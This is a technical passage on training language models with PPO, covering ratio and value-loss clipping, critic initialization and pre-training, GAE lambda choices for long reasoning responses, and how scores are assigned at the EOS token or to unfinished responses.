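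The measurement covers only the first token of each response, so the shares could differ later in the text, but the mismatch should be largest for improbable tokens. Qi and colleagues compared the two engines on a 30-billion-parameter model and found that the ratio was highly volatile for low-probability tokens, while the total variation distance was more stable. This is another reason they prefer to limit changes in probability.

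Many programs recompute the old probabilities with the training engine so that the ratios start at 1. However, the responses still come from the inference engine's slightly different distribution, and clipping no longer accounts for the difference. When Qi and colleagues made this change to a stable DPPO run, the mismatch between the engines grew and training collapsed. They recommend using the inference engine's probabilities directly, which also reduces training computation by about 25% because it skips a pass through the model.

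Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, argue instead for splitting the ratio in two:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}} = \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}}{\mu_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{mismatch}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}}_{\text{learning}}.$$

Here $\mu$ stands for probabilities from the inference engine and $\pi$ for those from the training engine. If a token has a mismatch of 1.15 and learning has raised its probability by 10%, the total ratio is 1.27, so clipping removes its upward gradient even though the policy has barely moved. If the mismatch is 0.85 and learning has raised the probability by 30%, the total ratio is 1.11, so the token keeps its gradient.

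Guan and colleagues therefore want two limits. They use a strict one for errors between engines, which discards a token if its ratio is too far from 1 in either direction, whatever its advantage. For learning, they use PPO's looser limit, which depends on the sign of the advantage. This differs from the recomputation that failed for Qi and colleagues because it still limits the mismatch between engines, but separately from PPO's limit.

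The split needs $\pi_{\text{old}}$, but in asynchronous training the policy keeps updating while long responses are still in progress, so the version that generated a token may no longer be available when the token reaches the training engine. A program can store old versions, run a separate model to compute the missing probabilities, or interrupt sampling before each update, but each option takes extra memory or time.

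Some programs instead clip the ratio of the current policy to an average of the current and sampling policies. Guan and colleagues prove that this only changes the limits on the ratio of the current policy to the sampling policy. With an equal average, for example, limiting the first ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 is equivalent to limiting the second to between 0.67 and 1.5. Guan and colleagues use a moving average of recent policy weights instead, and report faster training and better results.

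## Clipping the value function's loss

OpenAI's PPO code also limits how far the value function's predictions can move during training on one batch. The limit resembles ratio clipping, but it applies to a predicted reward instead of a ratio of probabilities, so its strength depends on the scale of the rewards.

### How the clipped loss works

For one position in a response, let $V_{\text{old}}$ be the prediction stored at sampling time, $V$ the current prediction, $\hat R$ the target and $\varepsilon_v$ the value clip range. The loss is

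$$\tfrac12\max\Big(\big(V-\hat R\big)^2,\;\big(\text{clip}(V,\,V_{\text{old}}-\varepsilon_v,\,V_{\text{old}}+\varepsilon_v)-\hat R\big)^2\Big).$$

The program computes two squared errors, one for the current prediction and one for the same prediction clipped to within $\varepsilon_v$ of the old one, and keeps the larger.

Suppose the old prediction is 0, the target is 2 and the clipping range is 0.2. After a few gradient steps, the prediction has risen to 0.5, with a squared error of $1.5^2 = 2.25$. The clipped prediction is 0.2, with a squared error of $1.8^2 = 3.24$. The loss uses the larger error, 3.24, which stays the same if the prediction moves slightly, so the gradient is zero. The table shows other cases, leaving out the factor of one half.

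| Current prediction | Plain squared error | Clipped squared error | Gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3.61 | 3.61 | up, toward the target |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.24 | none |
| 3.5 | 2.25 | 3.24 | none |
| 4 | 4 | 3.24 | down, toward the target |
| −0.5 | 6.25 | 4.84 | up, toward the target |

The last row shows why the loss uses the larger error. If it used only the clipped error, a prediction that had moved in the wrong direction to −0.5 would get no gradient, and nothing in this batch would correct it.

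The third row shows a side effect of clipping. A prediction of 3.5 overshoots the target by 1.5, but the loss doesn't correct it because the edge of the range is even farther from the target. The gradient is zero for every prediction between 0.2 and 3.8.

A prediction can therefore move only about 0.2 per batch, so moving from 0 to 2 takes about ten batches. As with ratio clipping, the limit is approximate, because clipping has no effect at the first gradient step and doesn't stop gradients from other positions from changing the prediction.

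Clipping slows the value function's learning more than it changes the predictions it converges to. Once a prediction matches the average of its targets, further updates are unlikely to move it outside the clipping range.

The clipped loss also makes logged results harder to compare. In the example, the log would show a loss of 3.24 when the prediction's squared error is 2.25. A run with clipping can therefore seem to have a worse value function than a run without it, even if their predictions are equally good. Logging the unclipped squared error avoids this.

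### From Baselines to language models

The original PPO paper uses a plain squared-error loss for the value function. The clipped version comes from PPO2, which OpenAI added to Baselines in November 2017, four months after releasing its first PPO code. Stable Baselines, a library derived from Baselines, lists value clipping and advantage normalization as changes to PPO that OpenAI did not document.

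PPO2's training function, which OpenAI published on GitHub, has a single clip range that defaults to 0.2. The code uses it for both the policy ratio and the value function, so changing the limit on one also changes the limit on the other.

In their 2023 post, Huang and colleagues found the same clipping in OpenAI's 2019 language-model code. Their 2024 replication of the TL;DR work has a separate clipping setting for the value function, but it is still 0.2.

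### A range measured in units of reward

A clip range of 0.2 for the ratio means the same thing at any reward scale, but the value clip range is a distance on that scale. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, the target in the example becomes 20, and the prediction needs about 100 batches to reach it instead of ten. If the developer divides the rewards by ten, the target becomes 0.2, and the prediction can reach it without being restricted by clipping.

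Rescaling the rewards therefore also changes the effect of value clipping, unless the developer rescales the clipping range by the same factor. The next table expresses a clipping range of 0.2 in standard deviations of the reward at the end of a response, ignoring KL penalties.

| Setting | Standard deviation of the reward | Range of 0.2, in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 style tasks, normalized scores only | 1 | 0.20 |
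| 2019 style tasks, after reward whitening | 4.9 | 0.04 |
| TL;DR replication, 1B reward model | 1.66 | 0.12 |
| TL;DR replication, 2.8B reward model | 1.36 | 0.15 |
| TL;DR replication, 6.9B reward model | 1.91 | 0.10 |
| Reward of 1 or 0, half the answers correct | 0.5 | 0.40 |

The second row follows from the whitening formula. With 24-token responses and scores that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the token rewards have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{24} = 0.204$, and whitening divides the rewards by this number. The same default clip range was therefore about ten times tighter in that setting than it would be for math problems with a reward of 1 or 0.

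Reward whitening also makes the limit change during training. In the earlier example of 35-token responses, the whitening multiplier fell from 6 to 1.5 as the average score rose from 1 to 4. A range of 0.2 would therefore widen from 0.033 to 0.133 in units of the original score.

The default range of 0.2 made more sense for the robot tasks in Baselines, where reward scaling kept returns at a roughly standard size. Without that scaling, the same range can be too tight or too loose, depending on the size of the returns.

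A comment in the Stable Baselines code warns that the clipping depends on the reward scaling, and Lightning Baselines3's *Source code for lightning_baselines3.on_policy_models.ppo* marks the same warning as important. OpenDILab's *value clip*, the documentation of a reinforcement learning library, describes the clipping range as a ratio of the old value, but in the Baselines formula the range is a fixed distance. A ratio would fail at an old value of 0, because the range would also be 0 and the prediction could not move.

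The limit could slow the value function's early training in the TL;DR replication, where Huang and colleagues start the value function as a copy of the reward model. The reward model produces strongly negative numbers before the end of a response. In one summary scored by the 1B reward model, the output was −4.87 at an early token and 0.65 at the EOS token. The value function would have to raise its prediction at the early token by about 5.5 to match the final score. At 0.2 per batch, that takes about 28 batches, or roughly 14,000 responses. This is a small part of a run of a million responses, but until then the advantages contain large prediction errors. Advantage whitening removes only the part of the error that all tokens share.

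### Evidence from simulated robots

In the 16-combination test, Engstrom and colleagues reported significant effects for all four operations except value clipping. The ICLR Blog Track tutorial cites this as a lack of evidence that value clipping helps, and includes it only to reproduce OpenAI's results faithfully.

In that test, half of the agents with value clipping trained on scaled rewards and half on raw rewards, so the same clipping range was not equally strict for both groups. The published comparison pools the two groups, so it could have missed an effect that depends on reward scale.

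Andrychowicz and colleagues found that value clipping hurt performance at every range they tested. They sampled 4,000 configurations for each of five tasks, choosing at random between no value clipping and ranges of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. They did not test 0.2 in this experiment, but it lies between 0.1 and 1, which both hurt performance.

A wide enough clipping range has no effect. A range of 1 still hurt performance in those tasks, which implies that value predictions often needed to move by more than 1 per batch. With rewards of 0 or 1, a range of 1 would almost never matter, so the finding that every tested range hurts may not hold at other reward scales.

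The two studies also measure performance differently. Andrychowicz and colleagues average an agent's results over the whole training run, which favors agents that learn quickly, while Engstrom and colleagues compare rewards at the end. If value clipping mainly slows the value function's learning, it could lower the average over training but barely change the final reward, which would reconcile the two studies.

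The Huber loss is a gentler way to limit the effect of large errors. It is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones, so the gradient of a large error stops growing but never becomes zero. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that it also did worse than the squared error on all five tasks, regardless of where it became linear. In these tasks, the value function apparently needed strong updates from its largest errors.

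Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested normalizing the value function's targets, with value clipping off because the two might interact. Normalization was crucial on two tasks, helped slightly on two others and significantly hurt on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues had seen a form of value normalization help on a walker task, and Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest that the missing value clipping could explain the difference. If so, normalization would help on this task with value clipping on and hurt with it off, though neither study tested that directly.

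### Evidence from language models

In the TL;DR replication, Huang and colleagues used PPO with a value clip range of 0.2 to train good summarization models. They never switched the clipping off, so their results don't show whether it contributed.

Zheng and colleagues varied value clipping together with the operations on rewards and advantages. They found that operations on the advantages conflicted with those on the value function. Two combinations converged:

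- reward scaling with value clipping
- normalizing and clipping both the rewards and the advantages, without value clipping

They recommend not mixing these methods. The experiment changed several operations at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of value clipping.

They also don't explain the conflict. One possibility is that a tightly clipped value function lags behind the returns, which leaves errors in the advantages that differ between prompts. Normalizing the advantages would then scale up those errors along with everything else. The first combination also fits the argument about units, since reward scaling makes the meaning of the value clip range more consistent.

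The paper's final recipe, PPO-max, clips both the value loss and the normalized rewards, so it matches neither combination. Its KL penalty or its early training of the value function could have prevented the instability. A value function that starts out accurate needs to change less, so clipping would interfere with it less.

### Current defaults and the case for keeping it

The language-model training toolkit Swift still sets the value clip range to 0.2 by default. Its defaults for the ratio's clip range, KL coefficient, value coefficient, discount factor and $\lambda$ also match those of the TL;DR replication. The value clip range therefore seems to have been inherited along with the other settings, so it is weak evidence that anyone found 0.2 to be the best choice for new models.

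Among general reinforcement learning libraries, DI-engine clips the value loss by default and Lightning Baselines3 does not. OpenAI's teaching version of PPO, described in its *Proximal Policy Optimization*, has no setting for value clipping, although it takes 80 gradient steps on the value function per batch.

The same setting can have different effects in different libraries. In Stable Baselines, leaving the value clip range at `None` applies the ratio's clip range to the value function too, and a negative number turns value clipping off. In Lightning Baselines3, `None` turns it off. Copying a configuration from one library to the other can therefore change the algorithm without causing an error.

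The usual argument for value clipping is that it stabilizes training. An annotated copy of the Baselines code on Hugging Face says it is meant to reduce variability while the value function trains, and OpenDILab's documentation says it keeps the value for a given state from changing too quickly. Rapid change is a reasonable concern when PPO trains on the same responses several times, because a single score that is high by chance could pull the value function too far and cause errors in the next batch's advantages.

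The reason for limiting policy changes only partly applies to the value function. A large policy change makes the stored responses unrepresentative of what the policy would now generate, whereas a large change in the value function leaves those responses and their scores as valid as before. It also leaves the current batch's advantages unchanged if the program computed them before the first gradient step. The remaining risk is overfitting to noisy targets, which a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data can also reduce. Unlike clipping, these methods don't stop learning at the positions where predictions are still far from their targets.

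Another approach, used in the 2026 critic recipe by Qi, Zhou and Lee, is to keep the value predictions within the range of possible rewards. This rules out impossible values without slowing changes within that range.

A value clipping range proportional to the standard deviation of the returns transfers more easily between reward models than a fixed 0.2. It also helps to log the share of positions where the clipped error exceeds the unclipped one. Clipping has almost no effect if that share stays near zero. If it stays high for many batches, the value function is probably lagging behind the returns, and a wider range or no clipping is worth testing.

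## How the value function is started and trained

Value clipping slows the critic for longer when its initial predictions are further from the values it has to learn. Bad initial predictions matter most in the first batches, when they can push the policy in a wrong direction before training corrects them.

### The available starting points

A critic is a language model with a small final layer, called a head, that turns the hidden state $h$ at each position (a list of $d$ numbers) into a single number, $w\cdot h+b$. Reward models have the same design, so a developer can copy the critic's body from almost any existing model and then has to choose how to initialize the head.

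Huang and colleagues found that OpenAI's 2019 code put the critic's head on the policy's own network and set $w$ and $b$ to 0. Every prediction therefore starts at 0, which is a reasonable guess when the scores have been normalized to a mean of 0. Setting $w$ to 0 also keeps the value loss from changing the rest of the shared network at the first gradient step, because the loss's gradient reaches those layers only through $w$.

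The same code gives a new reward model's head random weights:

$$w_i\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2\big),\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d+1}},\qquad b=0.$$

If the numbers in $h$ are about 1 in size, this makes the first outputs vary by about 1, however wide the model is. Stiennon and colleagues' paper omits the square root, but Huang and colleagues checked the code and call this a typo. For the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, where $h$ has 1,280 numbers, the printed formula would make the first outputs 36 times smaller.

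A developer can also initialize the critic as a copy of the SFT model with a new random head, or as a copy of the reward model, including its head. With any of these starting points, the developer can train the critic on responses from a fixed policy before PPO begins.

A randomly initialized value head can dominate the gradient early in training. In *S3AC* (2026), the 2,048-parameter head of a 35-billion-parameter model accounted for over 99% of the squared gradient norm during the first ten critic updates. Clipping the norm of the whole gradient then leaves the rest of the network with a gradient norm less than a tenth of the clipping limit.

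### What a reward model outputs in mid-sentence

The value function can start as a copy of the reward model, which already turns text into a number on the right scale. But the reward model's training loss uses only the output at the last token, so it doesn't train the outputs at earlier tokens to predict the final score.

Huang and colleagues list per-token outputs from their 1B reward model for the TL;DR summary that illustrated the limits of value clipping. The outputs lie between −7.04 and −1.83 until the last two tokens, a question mark and the EOS token, where they are 0.24 and 0.65.

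To turn these outputs into advantages, each one has to go with the right token. The output at a token comes after the model has read that token, so it is the value prediction for choosing the next one. The prediction that belongs to the EOS token is therefore the 0.24 at the question mark. The 0.65 is the score itself, and the critic's prediction after the last token counts as 0. With $\lambda=1$ and no KL penalty, each advantage is 0.65 minus the output at the preceding token:

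| Token chosen | Prediction before it | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Second | −4.87 | 5.52 |
| Third | −4.47 | 5.12 |
| Fourth | −5.85 | 6.50 |
| Fifth | −4.99 | 5.64 |
| Sixth | −7.04 | 7.69 |
| Third from last | −3.93 | 4.58 |
| Question mark | −1.83 | 2.48 |
| EOS | 0.24 | 0.41 |

A program that paired each token with its own output would give the EOS token an advantage of 0. It would also break the rule that a baseline must not depend on the token chosen.

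The advantages in the table are a poor measure of the summary's quality. The 1B model's scores have a standard deviation of 1.66, so a much worse summary, scoring two standard deviations lower, would still have positive advantages at most of these tokens.

With $\lambda=1$, errors in the value function's predictions add noise but no bias, because each prediction serves only as a baseline. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the advantage also includes predictions for later text. These depend on the token the policy chose, so their errors can add bias.

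### Results on short responses

Huang and colleagues nevertheless favor starting the value function from the reward model. They write that this can greatly improve the first gradients and reduce the policy's drift, but they cite earlier work for this claim and did not compare different starting points themselves.

*Tulu 3* (2024) compared two starting points for the critic when training a model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with a reward of 10 for a correct answer. The critic started either from a general reward model or from the same model as the policy, which had already been trained on preference pairs by direct preference optimization, a method that needs no reward model. The comparison covered six values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1 for each starting point. Both improved the policy, but starting from the reward model gave the highest GSM8K score and better averages on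 other benchmarks. The reward model had not been trained on this reward, so it probably helped because it had learned to judge answers.

Zheng and colleagues found less of a difference in their chat experiments. A critic copied from the reward model and one copied from the SFT model with a randomly initialized head converged to similar results, and the choice affected only the early part of training. Training the critic before PPO made the run steadier, and they recommend it instead of a learning-rate warm-up. PPO-max starts the critic from the reward model and also trains it before PPO.

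So initializing the value function from the reward model is at worst harmless on short responses. The result was very different on long chains of reasoning, for a reason that involves $\lambda$.

### How a final reward fades

GAE weights an error $n$ tokens ahead by $\lambda^n$, so in a long response, a score at the last token has little direct effect on the advantages of early tokens. With $\lambda=0.95$, the score's weight is 0.006 at a distance of 100 tokens and $5\times10^{-23}$ at 1,000. The advantages of early tokens therefore come from changes in the critic's predictions over roughly the next 20 tokens.

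This fading would be harmless with a perfect critic, since its predictions would already include the expected reward. But it also slows the critic's learning if the critic's targets use $\lambda=0.95$. Suppose that every response gets a reward of 1, all predictions start at 0, and the critic fits each batch's targets exactly. After the first batch, the prediction 1,000 tokens before the end is still almost 0. Each batch carries the reward back by another $1/(1-\lambda)=20$ tokens on average, so this prediction needs about 50 batches to reach one half. With $\lambda=1$, it is correct after one batch. A real network may learn faster because it shares weights between positions, but the targets for early tokens are still mostly the critic's old predictions.

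### The collapse on long reasoning

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on competition mathematics. A program scored correct answers 1 and wrong answers −1. They used no KL penalty and set $\lambda$ to 0.95. With ordinary PPO, responses became much shorter as soon as training began, and accuracy fell too.

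The checking program was unlikely to give higher scores to short answers, so Yuan and colleagues examined the advantages, which were larger for earlier tokens. They traced this to starting the critic from a reward model. The reward model's outputs rise as a response nears completion, which makes the temporal-difference errors positive, and GAE sums these errors from the end of the response toward the beginning.

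A simplified case helps explain why the responses shrank, which large advantages at early tokens don't explain by themselves. Suppose the critic predicts −5 everywhere and $\lambda=0.95$. Ending the response now with a wrong answer, for a reward of −1, gives the EOS token an advantage of −1 + 5 = 4. Continuing for 100 tokens to a correct answer, for a reward of 1, gives the current token an advantage of $0.95^{100}\times(1+5)$, or about 0.04. The policy therefore learns to stop, even though stopping earns a lower reward. With $\lambda=1$, the two advantages would be 4 and 6, and their difference would match the difference in reward.

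The method that Yuan and colleagues propose, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes:

1. Before PPO, they freeze the policy, sample responses from it, and train the critic on the observed returns until its loss levels off. They save this critic and start PPO from it.
2. During PPO, they compute GAE twice. The critic's targets use $\lambda=1$, and the policy's advantages use a smaller value.

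The collapse in length disappeared with the pre-trained critic. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, with a context limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Method | Critic trained first | $\lambda$ for the critic | $\lambda$ for the policy | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | no | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | – | – | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
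| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | yes | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%.

VC-PPO as a whole clearly fixes the failure, but the evidence doesn't show how much each of its two changes contributes. The paper reports the same 29.4% for VC-PPO without separate values of $\lambda$, so that version probably used 1 for both the policy and the critic. If so, no reported run combines a pre-trained critic with 0.95 for both, the combination that would show the effect of pre-training alone.

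The last four rows are more informative about the policy's $\lambda$. Even with a pre-trained critic, the score was 12 points lower with only observed returns than with $\lambda = 0.99$. Yuan and colleagues conclude that noise in the critic's targets does less harm than noise in the policy's advantages. This is plausible because minimizing squared error still moves the critic toward the average of its targets, however noisy they are.

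They also give a proof that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the policy gradient, but it holds only for $\lambda=1$. The proof removes the prediction for the current text, which is a valid baseline. When $\lambda<1$, the predictions for later text stay in the formula, and they depend on the chosen token, so errors in them bias the gradient.

These results differ from the earlier ones mostly because the settings differ. The TL;DR summaries had at most 53 tokens, the KL penalty kept the policy near the SFT model, and the critic was initialized from the same reward model that produced the score. A critic with wrong predictions could correct them before the policy had moved far. In the VC-PPO experiments, responses were over a hundred times longer and nothing kept the policy near its starting model.

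### How much pre-training the critic needs

Yuan and colleagues varied how long they pre-trained the value function and compared the policies after 100 steps of PPO. Accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of pre-training, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. They attribute the drop at 150 steps to overfitting, though a five-point difference on 30 problems could also be due to chance.

The critic's loss fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues interpret the first stage as the critic finding the right range of values, and the second as it learning which tokens improve the chances of success. A short warm-up would cover only the first stage, and the gain from extending it from 50 to 100 steps suggests that the second stage matters too.

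In their 2026 critic experiments, by contrast, Qi and colleagues found that critic warm-up brought no benefit on their small set of solvable problems, so they trained the policy and critic together from the first iteration. These runs returned to each problem about a thousand times, which gave the critic ample opportunity to catch up. In the larger experiments, they trained the critic alone for the first 15 iterations in every critic-based method, so those results don't show whether warm-up helped.

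*Le Critique* (2026) started its critic as a copy of the base policy with a randomly initialized head and pre-trained it for only 20 steps, to keep the number of responses comparable with a method that had no critic. The paper suggests longer pre-training on responses from several policies, because a critic trained on one fixed policy may fit it too closely and adapt poorly once the policy changes.

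*S3AC* tested this idea. The critic that had seen several policies' responses predicted returns better early in PPO, and its policy learned faster and performed better after the same number of updates. The gap between the critics narrowed as the other critic adapted. The two critics also received different amounts of data, so the variety of policies may not be the only cause of the difference.

*T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, warms up its critic for a full epoch of about 15,000 tasks before the first policy update. It compares this critic with one that had no warm-up, but the two runs also used different training tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the warm-up.

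Pre-training can't keep the critic accurate as the policy changes, so most recipes have the critic learn faster than the policy. VC-PPO set the critic's learning rate to twice the policy's, and Qi and colleagues set it to ten times the policy's. *Limite 1B* (2026) instead used half the policy's rate but updated the critic twice for each policy update.

### Matching λ to the length of the response

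VC-PPO still uses one $\lambda$ for all responses to train the policy. *VAPO* (2025), a later method from the same company, ByteDance, makes it depend on the length. The weights in GAE add up to about $1/(1-\lambda)$, which measures how many tokens ahead the estimate looks. *VAPO* sets this number to a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of the response length $L$:

$$\frac{1}{1-\lambda}=\alpha L \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = 1-\frac{1}{\alpha L}.$$

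With $\alpha=0.5$, $\lambda$ is 0.98 for 100 tokens and 0.998 for 1,000. For long responses, the weight of the last error at the first token then approaches $e^{-1/\alpha}$ and hardly depends on length. *Limite 1B* also keeps this weight from depending on length by setting $\lambda=0.5^{1/L}$, which makes it about one half. The next table compares these rules.

| Rule for $\lambda$ | Weight at 100 tokens | At 1,000 | At 10,000 |
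| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | $6\times10^{-23}$ | $2\times10^{-223}$ |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | $4\times10^{-5}$ | $2\times10^{-44}$ |
| $1-1/(0.4L)$ | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| $0.5^{1/L}$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*VAPO* reached 60.4% on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-32B, ten points above DAPO, and none of its runs crashed. It combines the length-dependent $\lambda$ with a pre-trained critic, separate values of $\lambda$, a higher upper clip limit, per-token averaging and other changes, so only part of the lead can come from the length-dependent $\lambda$.

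Qi and colleagues tested the length-dependent rule more directly on their small dataset. A fixed $\lambda$ of 0.99 raised the training reward fastest, but accuracy on the held-out AIME 2025 problems fell after an early peak. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy did not fall this way, but learning was slower. The length-dependent rule with $\alpha=0.4$ gave faster learning than $\lambda=1$ and less overfitting than $\lambda=0.99$.

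#### Why the best value depends on the batch

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, explain when relying on the critic pays off. A larger batch averages out noise in the gradient, but it can't remove a bias that comes from the critic. They measure how well the gradient of a batch of $B$ responses points in the true direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for perfect agreement:

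$$\text{expected cosine}\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}.$$

Here $c$ is the cosine for a batch so large that noise no longer matters, and $\nu$ measures the noise. Suppose a critic-based method has $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, and an unbiased method without a critic has $c=1$ and $\nu=400$. Their cosines are 0.50 and 0.37 with 64 responses, and 0.79 and 0.95 with 4,096. The critic therefore helps in batches of fewer than about 430 responses and hurts in larger ones.

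Wei and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on mathematics with batches of 4 to 4,096 responses. All critics were pre-trained and learned from observed returns. PPO generally did better than GRPO at small batch sizes. With $\alpha=0.1$, where the final reward has almost no direct weight at the first token, GRPO did better from 1,024 responses upward. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 or 1.5, GRPO eventually matched PPO but never beat it. In terminal tasks with contexts of up to 65,536 tokens, GRPO needed 2,048 responses, the largest batch tested, to match PPO, though each of those settings was run only once.

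A high $\alpha$ is therefore safer when batches are large or the critic is poor, and a lower one can help when responses take a lot of compute to generate and batches are small.

### Better targets and bounded predictions

The critic's own $\lambda$ is less controversial. VC-PPO, *VAPO*, *Limite 1B*, *T1*, and Wei and colleagues all set it to 1, so the critic learns from the rewards the responses actually received.

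Qi and colleagues tested this change separately. With the policy's $\lambda$ at 0.99, switching the critic's targets from $\lambda=0.99$ to the observed reward made training steadier and faster. They also found that the usual measure of a critic's accuracy can mislead. Explained variance is

$$1-\frac{\text{Var}(\text{target}-V)}{\text{Var}(\text{target})},$$

and a value near 1 normally means good predictions. With the old targets it quickly approached 1 while training was unstable, because those targets consisted largely of the critic's own earlier predictions. A developer should therefore compute it against observed returns, whatever targets the critic trains on.

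Their other change concerns the range of the predictions. A linear head can output any number, even when every possible reward lies between 0 and 1. In their runs, it produced values outside this range and the training reward became unstable. They therefore pass the head's output $z$ through an arctangent:

$$V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max}-R_{\min})\left(\frac12+\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right).$$

An output of 0 gives the middle of the range, so a value head that starts at zero would predict 0.5 when rewards are 0 or 1. The prediction approaches the ends of the range slowly, reaching 0.99 only at an output of about 32. With this bound, training at $\lambda=0.99$ became stable and the reward approached 1. On the larger dataset, removing the bound slowed learning and lowered accuracy on AIME 2025.

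Bounding the value function's output would also prevent the worst early predictions that come from initializing it from the reward model, such as −7 when the lowest possible reward is 0. But a bound requires a known range of returns. A reward model's raw score has no fixed range, and KL penalties in the token rewards can push a return beyond the range of the score. Clipping the scores and putting the KL penalty in the loss instead would give the returns a known range.

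Developers can also make the critic's task easier by showing it the reference answer. This adds no bias, because the answer is fixed by the prompt and doesn't depend on the token the policy chooses. In experiments by Qi and colleagues, showing the critic the answer made it more accurate and helped the policy learn faster on both datasets. The policy also overfitted sooner on the small dataset, but training on the larger one improved its results on AIME 2025. For open-ended tasks with written grading criteria, showing the critic those criteria improved its predictions but didn't improve the policy.

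## How the end of a response is handled

If the program reads the score at a position where the reward model was not trained to give one, the critic learns to predict an unreliable score and the policy learns to raise it. A response cut off by the length limit has no position where the reward model was trained to give a score, so the program needs a separate rule for it.

### Where the reward model gives a score

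The reward model's training loss uses only the model's output at the last token. In the TL;DR replication, the last token is EOS, so Huang and colleagues read the score there. The reward model's outputs at other tokens were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined.

The marker doesn't have to be the EOS token. Huang and colleagues cite Andrej Karpathy's remark that OpenAI's newer GPT systems read the reward at a dedicated reward token. Any marker works if reward-model training and PPO both read the output there.

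The replication's code finds the EOS token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one position. For a 35-token summary in a row with 53 response positions, the first padding token is at position 36, so the code reads the score at position 35. If the row has no padding, the code reads the score at the last position. This is correct if the EOS token is the 53rd token. Otherwise the summary is unfinished, and the score comes from a position that the loss never used.

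The paper's examples include scores between −5.6 and −9.0 for summaries from base models without fine-tuning. None of these summaries reaches an EOS token. They are often repetitive and off topic, but the scores are not a valid measure of how bad they are.

### The EOS trick

Huang and colleagues noticed that summaries from OpenAI's released TL;DR model always had fewer than 48 tokens and always ended with an EOS token. They reconstructed a procedure that would explain this and call it the EOS trick:

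1. Sample a fixed number of tokens, continuing even after an EOS token. OpenAI's number was 48, which corresponds to 53 with Pythia's tokenizer.
2. Cut the response at the first EOS token and replace everything after it with padding.
3. Pass the shortened response to the reward model and read the score at the EOS token.
4. If the response contains no EOS token, replace its score with −1.

The replication follows these steps, but it is partly an inference that Stiennon and colleagues did too. Huang and colleagues link the first two steps to specific lines of OpenAI's code. For the last step, they only "suspect" that OpenAI used −1, based on a similar rule in the 2019 code.

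In their earlier post, Huang and colleagues (2023) described the same OpenAI code differently. They wrote that it stops sampling at the EOS token and reads the score one position before it. Sampling past the EOS token wouldn't change the text before it, because later tokens can't affect earlier ones. It would only waste computation, about a third of the total for a 35-token summary.

The position where the score is read matters more. In the summary that illustrated the critic's starting values, the 1B reward model outputs 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token after it. Reading the score one position early is safe if the reward model was trained that way, but the score then can't depend on whether the response ended there.

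The trick has two stated purposes in the replication paper. It ensures that every response has a defined score, and it encourages short summaries. The second effect is narrow because the penalty applies only at the length limit. A finished summary of 52 tokens incurs no penalty, the same as one of 20 tokens. PPO did make the summaries longer. Reward whitening, by contrast, can change the value of every additional token.

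### The 2019 rule about periods

OpenAI's earlier style tasks didn't use the EOS token. Ziegler and colleagues wanted continuations to stop at the end of a sentence to make comparison easier for human labelers, so they required a period between tokens 16 and 24, which they call a crude approximation of the end of a sentence.

The program sampled 24 tokens and looked for the first period at or after position 16. It replaced everything after that period with padding and scored what remained. If there was no such period, it set the score to −1. For samples that labelers would see, the program instead drew new continuations until one had such a period. The summarization tasks used the same rule, but with a line break between tokens 55 and 75 instead of a period.

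Unlike the EOS trick, this rule also penalizes ending too early. A continuation whose only period is at token 10 gets −1, however good its first sentence is. The policy also can't stop at token 12, whereas a TL;DR policy can emit EOS at any point.

The 2019 code always read the score at the last of the 24 positions, even when that position held padding. This should still give the score at the period. In an example from the 2023 post, the network gives the same output at each padding position as at the last real token before it. Those outputs are next-token predictions, but the reward model uses the same kind of network.

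### What a score of −1 is worth

The number −1 isn't a penalty by itself. Let $q$ be the probability that a response finishes, $\bar s$ the average score of finished responses and $c$ the score for unfinished ones. Leaving out the KL penalty, the expected score is

$$q\,\bar s + (1-q)\,c \;=\; c + q\,(\bar s - c).$$

Finishing more often raises the expected score only if $\bar s$ is greater than $c$, and the difference $\bar s - c$ measures the strength of the incentive.

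In 2019, after normalization, a score of −1 was one standard deviation below the original model's average. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of finished continuations would still have scored lower.

The TL;DR replication copied the score of −1 for unfinished summaries, but it only shifts the other scores so that human-written summaries average 0, without rescaling them. Two of the SFT summaries printed in the paper score −3.42 and −3.99, so unfinished summaries of those posts would have scored 2.4 and 3.0 points higher.

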